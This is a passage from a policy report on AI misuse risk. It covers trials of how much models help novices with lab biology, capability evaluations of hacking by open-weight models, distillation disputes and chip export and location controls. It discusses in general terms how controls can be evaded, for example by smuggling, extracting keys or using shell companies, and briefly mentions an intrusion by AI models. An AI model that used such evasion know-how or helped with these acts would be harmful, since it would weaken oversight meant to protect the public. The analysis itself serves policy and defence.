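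Models do worse when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this with 20 real decisions from the records of working laboratories, with the scientists' choices hidden. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the grading criteria, with a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a beginner wouldn't know which hint to give. The grading may be slightly too strict, because the criteria come from what each laboratory decided, and another choice might have worked as well.

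A model that scores well on written tests may still not be useful in the lab, for several reasons. Exam questions supply the relevant facts in technical language, whereas a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Real experimental data is also messier than the material in many tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test built from raw data because earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers. Finally, even when the model gives the right answer, someone still has to carry it out.

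Mistakes in the laboratory can also take a long time to appear. Suppose a procedure has five week-long steps, and a beginner gets each step right 80% of the time. If a check after every step reveals mistakes, the beginner can repeat only the failed steps and will finish in about six weeks on average. If mistakes show up only at the end, the beginner has to start again each time, and the average is about 15 weeks. Programmers can shorten a search by running fifty copies of an agent at once, but extra copies of an AI adviser don't shorten a laboratory step that takes a week.

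### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much models help with laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

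Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The study had five tasks, and the main measure was how many participants completed a core sequence of three. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| Measure | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
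| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the single task with the clearest gain | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models therefore made no detectable difference to the main result, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have greatly reduced success or increased it to more than two and a half times the level without them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

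The partial results suggest a modest benefit. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and in the task with the clearest gain they succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result.

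Some findings support the view that people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. Researchers had expected one task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the group without models completed it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Videos can show manual skills that are hard to describe in text, and YouTube has been free for two decades, so these skills had already become somewhat easier to learn before chatbots existed.

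The trial also left out some barriers that a real offender would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined person could take a year.

### Bad advice and unskilled hands

At first, the trial seemed to show that the physical work was what stopped beginners. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right components on a computer before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI models as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggests that about four in five failed at the lab work.

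In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants requested the right components along with several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the right components in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used the right method. Of those 29, 41% succeeded at the bench, about twice the apparent rate.

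The difference matters to anyone relying on this difficulty. If all 60 people who requested components had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. Part of what looked like a need for tacit knowledge was a computing problem, and agents have become much better at solving such problems.

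### Developers' own studies

AI companies could have settled some of this, but by July 2025 only one of seven leading developers had reported a trial of how much its models helped people with dangerous work, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). That developer, Anthropic, gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. Its more recent studies also test written plans, so they can't measure laboratory skill.

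Anthropic's studies show that the plans are improving, though not steadily. Nobody in the trial of written procedures summarised in *Section 2* produced a complete procedure, but people using Claude Mythos Preview made fewer critical mistakes than people using two earlier models. They averaged 4.3 mistakes, compared with 5.6 with Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with its successor, Opus 4.6.

For the September system card, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented threat. Two teams had a specialist in the subject, and three had a general biologist. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that models can replace some of the expertise needed for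 planning.

Checking a plan still took expertise. Anthropic reports that the model made tenfold scaling errors and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge it usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward. In a separate exercise, biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped, a score that meant it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it as comparable to a world-leading specialist.

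A similar exercise in November, with Claude Mythos 5.2, had more participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to match the reports, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said the task would have been impossible in the time without the model. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The estimates of time saved may also be unreliable, since METR's programmers in 2025 believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's next danger level, but complains that nobody knows what score would have counted as reaching it.

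Anthropic does not rely on the difficulty of laboratory work. It can't rule out that its models could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it applies the same safeguards as if they could.

### Robots and hired laboratories

Someone without bench skills could also get a machine to do the work. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to Ginkgo Bioworks, a company where AI-controlled robots have replaced laboratory benches. The robots are meant to take over researchers' most laborious tasks. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratories where experiments run around the clock. The title suggests that people still have to deal with breakdowns, though they may not have to be in the room.

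General-purpose robots are improving too. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The same month, the testing company Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, although OpenAI sells it as a general-purpose model rather than a robot controller.

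A 96% success rate is good for packing parts, because a worker can pick up a part that the robot drops. It is much less adequate for a long procedure in which one slip ruins the sample. If each step succeeded 96% of the time, a 20-step procedure would work 44% of the time and a 50-step procedure only 13%. Tests in simulation also miss contamination, because a simulated robot can't contaminate anything. The same caution applies to Sequitur Research's test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, which was run in simulation, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

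Hiring a laboratory is a more practical way around the problem today. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that Claude models designed 1,320 molecules meant to attach to 15 biological targets, and that two outside companies tested them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports success against 14 targets. Because the contractors did the laboratory work, a customer could have had almost no bench skill.

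Manufacturing can work the same way. Anthropic says its newest models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A customer can send a design to a factory instead of learning to build it. This doesn't extend to products such as advanced chips, which depend on machines that few factories have.

People can hire contractors who have the tacit knowledge they lack, but contractors see what the customer wants and can refuse the job. Nobody has that chance to refuse when a beginner learns the skills at home. Lack of tacit knowledge used to stop nearly everyone. If people can hire contractors instead, stopping them would depend on how carefully a few companies vet their customers, as it already does with companies that make DNA to order.

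### What would show the barrier failing

Laboratory skill has remained an obstacle for AI agents at least a year longer than writing software has. The share of Remote Labor Index projects that the best agent could complete rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41% in November 2026. Over roughly the same period, no plan in Anthropic's biology exercises scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

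The Active Site result is dated, however, because the trial tested models from summer 2025. Those models had not removed much of the difficulty of digital tasks either. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to METR. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues were still looking ahead to studies with more advanced models.

Repeating the trial with current models would be the most useful test. The co-author writing for METR, who would like such trials about every six months, gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. If the group without models again completed the core tasks 6.6% of the time, the group with models would have to reach about 22%. A trial of the same size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the new trial wouldn't need to be much bigger. A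 larger gain would be more worrying, but the risk might not rise in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Robots would need a different test, because a trial of beginners can't detect a machine that does the work in their place. A customer with no laboratory training could give an automated laboratory a harmless but demanding goal, and observers could count how often skilled staff had to step in. If the work regularly succeeded without their help, automation would be providing cheap skilled labour, however novices scored in trials.

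## How fast a capability spreads beyond the leading laboratories

Most of the evidence so far comes from the best models of their day, and the people a lever is meant to stop may not have those models. *Diffusion lag* is the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. During this lag, a friction may be gone for one company and its partners but still hold back everyone else.

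Ordinary uses face hardly any lag, because AI companies sell their models. A bank that wants to translate its old programs can start on the day a better model goes on sale. The lag matters when a developer withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or blocks certain uses or customers.

One way a capability can spread faster beyond the leading laboratories is through an *open-weight release*, which lets anyone download a model and run it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that nobody can reverse such a release, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. Another is distillation, in which a developer that is behind trains its model on the outputs of a leader's model.

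Falling prices also help a capability spread. An attempt at AISI's 32-step network attack, with a limit of 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. The Opus attempt cost less than $1 per million tokens, so developers evidently give large discounts on such runs. An attempt with Mythos Preview therefore probably cost much less than the $2,500 its list price implies.

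### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of learning to train models with less computing power. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the *access effect*), and each developer can get better performance from the same budget (the *performance effect*). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction for models that learn from less data.

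In Pilz, Heim and Brown's illustration, the developer with the largest budget reaches a capability first. Further improvements let a developer with a moderate budget reach it too, but by then the leader can train a considerably better model.

If the leader spends *R* times as much as the follower, and training becomes *g* times as efficient each year, the follower reaches the leader's present level after ln *R* / ln *g* years. If the leader spends 20 times as much and efficiency triples each year, the lag is ln 20 / ln 3, or about 2.7 years. If agents doing AI research raised the yearly improvement to tenfold, the lag would fall to 1.3 years. The follower would get each capability sooner, but the leader would still have 20 times as much computing power. This assumes that both know the same methods and that the follower trains its own model, since someone who downloads an open-weight model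 needs no training budget.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies with *frontier targets*, meaning the most capable models at any given time, from those with *fixed-capability targets*, such as stopping novices from hacking a power grid. Chip controls can limit how many groups build the enormous clusters that frontier models need, but they can't stop someone with eight GPUs in a basement from reaching a fixed capability once its cost has fallen far enough. Toner compares a fixed capability to a nuclear weapon that took less uranium to build every year. Because ordinary soil contains a little uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

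Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She is open to all three measures but thinks they can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. She calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its spread an *adaptation buffer*, because people know what is coming and can prepare defences. Delaying wide release lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting the capability earlier, which is one reason to run trials like Active Site's.

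Bernardi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which models exist and who can use them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend also reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, which they call adaptation. They still consider the controls crucial, and warn that adaptation does not excuse risky releases.

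Both arguments depend on defences arriving before the capability spreads. Toner admits that the defences may come too late, especially if AI advances very fast or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking.

### The lag in general ability, coding and hacking

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the newest measurements. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* analyses scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

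| Ability | Source | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Coding | Doubleword, undated | 1 to 2 months, down from 15 |
| Separate hacking tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Complete simulated attacks | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking overall | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
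| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

The coding figure probably understates the lag in porting, which means moving programs to other programming languages. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing code, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74%, close behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's private porting test, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.0 also did much worse than Opus 4.6 in the kernel tests, although the two models came out within a week of each other.

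AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the open models matched closed models that came out before the big jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, was an early test of how fast capabilities spread. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. UK AISI and CAISI then found, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), that it was well behind the best American models at hacking. On a test with 41 browser flaws, those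 models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading closed models on the simulated network attack depends on the measure. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, three months after AISI reported the first such success, by Mythos Preview. The best closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, a rate Kimi K3 had not matched. If one successful attack is enough to make a policy fail, the relevant lag is the shortest of these, three months.

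By October, open-weight models could write working exploits too. Epoch AI reports that for six Firefox releases, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. In April, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built an exploit from repaired flaws for less than $2,000. The software was different, so the comparison is rough, but GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, achieved a similar result about six months after the withheld Mythos Preview.

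### Two ways to count months

The usual way to measure how far an open model lags behind closed models is to find how long ago a closed model first reached its score. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index in April 2026. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

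Open models may take longer to reach today's frontier than their past lag suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that in June GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model was much more capable. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of 8 points, and the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If open models improve at that rate, they need about seven months to gain 8 points. A policy reviewer planning defences against today's best models should probably assume seven months rather than four, though any single capability may arrive sooner.

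### The distillation dispute

The length of the lag depends partly on whether followers can keep learning from the leaders' models. According to Just Security, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, a number a busy programmer could easily exceed.

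On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In a passage CyberScoop quotes, the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. They also argue that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out what the company spent on acquiring data this way. They write only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

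China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a common, neutral technique, says American companies have distilled Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, confirms that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. Building on an open model differs from collecting a closed model's outputs against its owner's terms, though both let one developer benefit from another's work.

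OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distillation by contract, but it is not illegal in itself, and a contract is hard to enforce against an anonymous account in another country. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese documents to describe how ordinary the practice has become. In a 2024 academic project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers who are short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

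Reuters reported disagreement about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The advisory can't settle the question, because evidence of extensive distillation doesn't show how good the companies' models would have been without it.

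### The nine-month estimate

In internal discussions in October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about three to six months, and thought it could widen to nine if distillation became impossible, according to a report by The Information that Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*. These estimates imply that distillation shortens the gap by three to six months. Distillation therefore explains much of why the Chinese models are so close, but a developer that would be only nine months behind without it must also be good at the rest of model development.

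Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also reports a possible lag of up to nine months, and blames export controls and immature Chinese chip platforms as well as the crackdown on distillation. Parekh gives the details:

- **Distillation.** Since September, OpenAI and Anthropic have policed it much more aggressively. Chinese researchers say that the companies now serve weaker answers to suspicious accounts.
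- **Rented chips.** A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres in five countries that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot had relied on foreign data centres to train Kimi K3.
- **Bought chips.** The United States cracked down on smuggling about a year ago, and Nvidia announced in November that it was halting sales to China.

A nine-month lag would not be unusual by some measures. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in May, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The nine-month estimate is also third-hand and assumes that distillation stops completely. If the lag widens in 2027, it will be hard to say why, because the chip rules and the crackdown on distillation arrived within weeks of each other. A wider lag would delay the spread of future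 capabilities, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would remain available to anyone who had downloaded them.

### When the replacement takes longer than the lag

Suppose that in January 2027 a laboratory's model removes the friction a policy depends on, and that replacing the policy takes 18 months. If the lag is nine months, the friction protects the policy until October 2027. The replacement arrives in July 2028, so the policy goes without support for nine months. In general:

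months without support = delay before starting + time to replace the lever − diffusion lag

A negative answer means that there is no gap. The table shows how the answer changes with the lag and with a six-month delay before work begins:

| Diffusion lag | Work starts at once | Work starts after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 24 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 15 months |
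| 18 months | 0 months | 6 months |

The top row applies to anyone who can use the laboratory's model from the first day, so one policy may have different gaps for different people. Lengthening the lag from four months to nine saves five months. Starting five months earlier would save the same amount, and a government usually has more control over when it starts than over the lag.

The replacement control must also work against better models than the one that prompted it. If the lag stays at nine months, open models in July 2028 will match the frontier of October 2027, and if it shrinks to four months, they will match the frontier of March 2028. Officials who design a control in January 2027 must therefore plan for abilities that no laboratory's models have yet.

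### Benchmarks and practical use

The lag between open and leading models on benchmarks can be a poor guide to when a capability becomes available outside the leading laboratories. Open models often look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can tune them to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results from 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI found a larger discrepancy for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appeared only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose.

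Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, storing them would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and running the model would take more. Most users would have to rent that hardware, and a rental company can refuse a customer. This obstacle shrinks over time as smaller models become more capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier models from a year or less before.

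But the practical lag can also be shorter than the measured lag, because many acts don't need the best model. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If checking were free and attempts were independent, a model that cost $0.28 per attempt would need to succeed only 2.2% of the time to match Opus's price per success. An open model can therefore score far lower on a benchmark and still remove the difficulty for someone who can reliably check whether an attempt worked.

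Better software can also improve a model's performance after release, as Codex improved GPT-5's at rerunning papers. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also gives the opposing argument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

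For a particular policy, it is safer to test each major open-weight model on the act the policy should prevent than to rely on a general estimate of how far open models lag behind the leading ones. PortBench comes close to such a test for the difficulty of leaving a software supplier. If an open-weight model matched GPT-5.5's 78%, that difficulty would be disappearing for people whom no AI company could refuse to serve, whatever the average lag was by then.

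## Replacing friction with controls on chips and on access

When agents make an act easy, anyone who wants to prevent it needs a barrier that skilled labour can't remove. Some barriers depend on physical things, such as a machine that only one company makes, and others depend on knowing who a customer is. Most of these barriers also rely partly on friction, so replacing lost friction with one of them may only postpone the problem.

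| Control | What it rests on | The part that is friction | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and memory | Foreign factories that China can't yet match | The engineering needed to build substitutes | In force; a bill before Congress would extend it |
| Chip location checks | The speed of signals and a secret stored in the chip | Getting the secret out | Not yet law; before Congress |
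| Rules on renting chips abroad | Licences, and data centres' knowledge of their customers | Hiding who owns a customer | In force since 19 November |
| Identity checks for the strongest models | The developer's servers and its vetting | Passing as a legitimate user | Company policy |
| DNA order screening | Suppliers' control of the material | Disguising the order or the buyer | A 2024 US framework tied it to federal research money; a 2025 order called for a replacement |

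### Machines and memory

China's shortage of advanced chips depends heavily on controls over the machines and memory needed to make them. The most important machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire argues that these controls still constrain China. He says they have kept the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking, which Nvidia last used for a chip it released in 2020.

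Worse chipmaking machines also waste more silicon. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, compared with 90% of TSMC's. To get 90 working chips, TSMC has to make 100 and SMIC more than 180.

The United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could obtain as many as 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it would not have enough memory for the rest.

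In the long run this control is partly friction too, because a country with good enough engineers can build its own machines. Agents can help with the design and the software, but someone still has to make the lenses, light sources and moving parts, and each failed attempt uses up a physical prototype. The work is therefore more like laboratory science than like porting software, and cheap digital labour will probably speed it up much less than it speeds up porting.

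A ban on repairing the chipmaking machines already in Chinese factories would work sooner than a ban on selling new ones, which leaves the existing machines running. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict both sales of immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which are a step below ASML's best, and support for those already delivered. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls.

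*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators have since softened the part on repairs, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of being banned from doing so. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but these measures are not yet law.

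The cost falls mainly on companies outside the United States. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. In October, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk under a version of the MATCH Act that would have barred both sales and servicing. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable", according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

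*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that the European Union's trade commissioner has also voiced serious concerns. The outlet belongs to the Chinese state and has a strong incentive to publicise a quarrel between allies, but the quarrel is real. Agents can't build ASML's machines, but if the Dutch government stopped cooperating, it could help SMIC more than any number of agents could.

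### Checking where a chip is

Export rules are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers containing its chips into China. One remedy is to have each chip prove its location, which in principle takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip.
2. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
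3. The chip uses its key to sign the number and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

The timing works because no signal can travel faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after a round trip of *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If they answer a server there within 2 milliseconds, they are within 200 kilometres of it. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

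The test can show that a chip is near the server, but not that it is in China. A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network, and a chip that doesn't reply may be in a smuggler's warehouse or just switched off. These results are only reasons to send an inspector. The test also can't identify who is using the chip, and a company in Beijing could be using one in Malaysia.

Agents can't change the speed of light, but the secrecy of the key depends partly on friction. Anyone who extracts the key can answer from elsewhere and defeat the check. Some of the software that protects the key may have flaws that agents can find easily. Attacking the hardware is harder to automate, since it takes equipment and a failed attempt may destroy an expensive chip.

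The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would require some form of checking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Commerce would have a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, which could be software, hardware or periodic audits of the buyer's site. Officials would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month on those terms, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027 and the stronger ones until late 2030.

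Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner might know when to expect them. The objection is sound because surprise visits can be very effective. Suppose a data centre has sold 500 of its 10,000 chips to smugglers. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips chosen at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 50 chips are gone, the chance falls to 26%. Inspections can therefore catch large diversions by checking only a few chips, but they miss many small ones.

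The readiness of remote checks is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

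Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster somewhat. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software, which can track chips for US government audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the software can indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. A condition of sale binds customers who deal with Nvidia openly, but it constrains buyers further down the chain much less.

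### Renting chips abroad

Until last month, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The US Commerce Department ended that with a rule, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It has two main parts:

- **Data centres anywhere in the world.** Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. Officials decide case by case.
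- **Five countries with a high risk of smuggling.** Advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand need a licence whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s or 330 of its newer B200s, using the chip speeds that Blablová and Rahman list. Data centres that share work as a single system count as one. To rent the equivalent of 200,000 H100s while staying just under the limit, a customer would need more than 260 unconnected data centres, and couldn't easily train one model across them. Running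 finished models for users is easier to split up, so the rule will probably restrict it less than training.

The rule applied immediately to new shipments. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The recommendation systems of online shops and social media are exempt. Officials are taking comments until 19 January and may still change the details. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, considers some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements open to challenge.

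Checking customers is the weak part. Under the rule, data centres should find out who owns a customer, directly or indirectly, but an owner who wants to stay hidden can set up companies and produce paperwork. Agents make this skilled clerical work cheaper. They also make it cheaper to read ownership records, which helps the data centre. A customer that pays for tens of thousands of chips and keeps them busy for months is harder to disguise.

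The authorities also have to act on what they find. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, recounts reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry and that a proposal to blacklist the firm stalled for months. The department blacklisted it on 23 November, after the delay became a scandal. Better customer checks would not have helped, because officials already knew about the firm.

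### Do tighter controls help China build its own chips?

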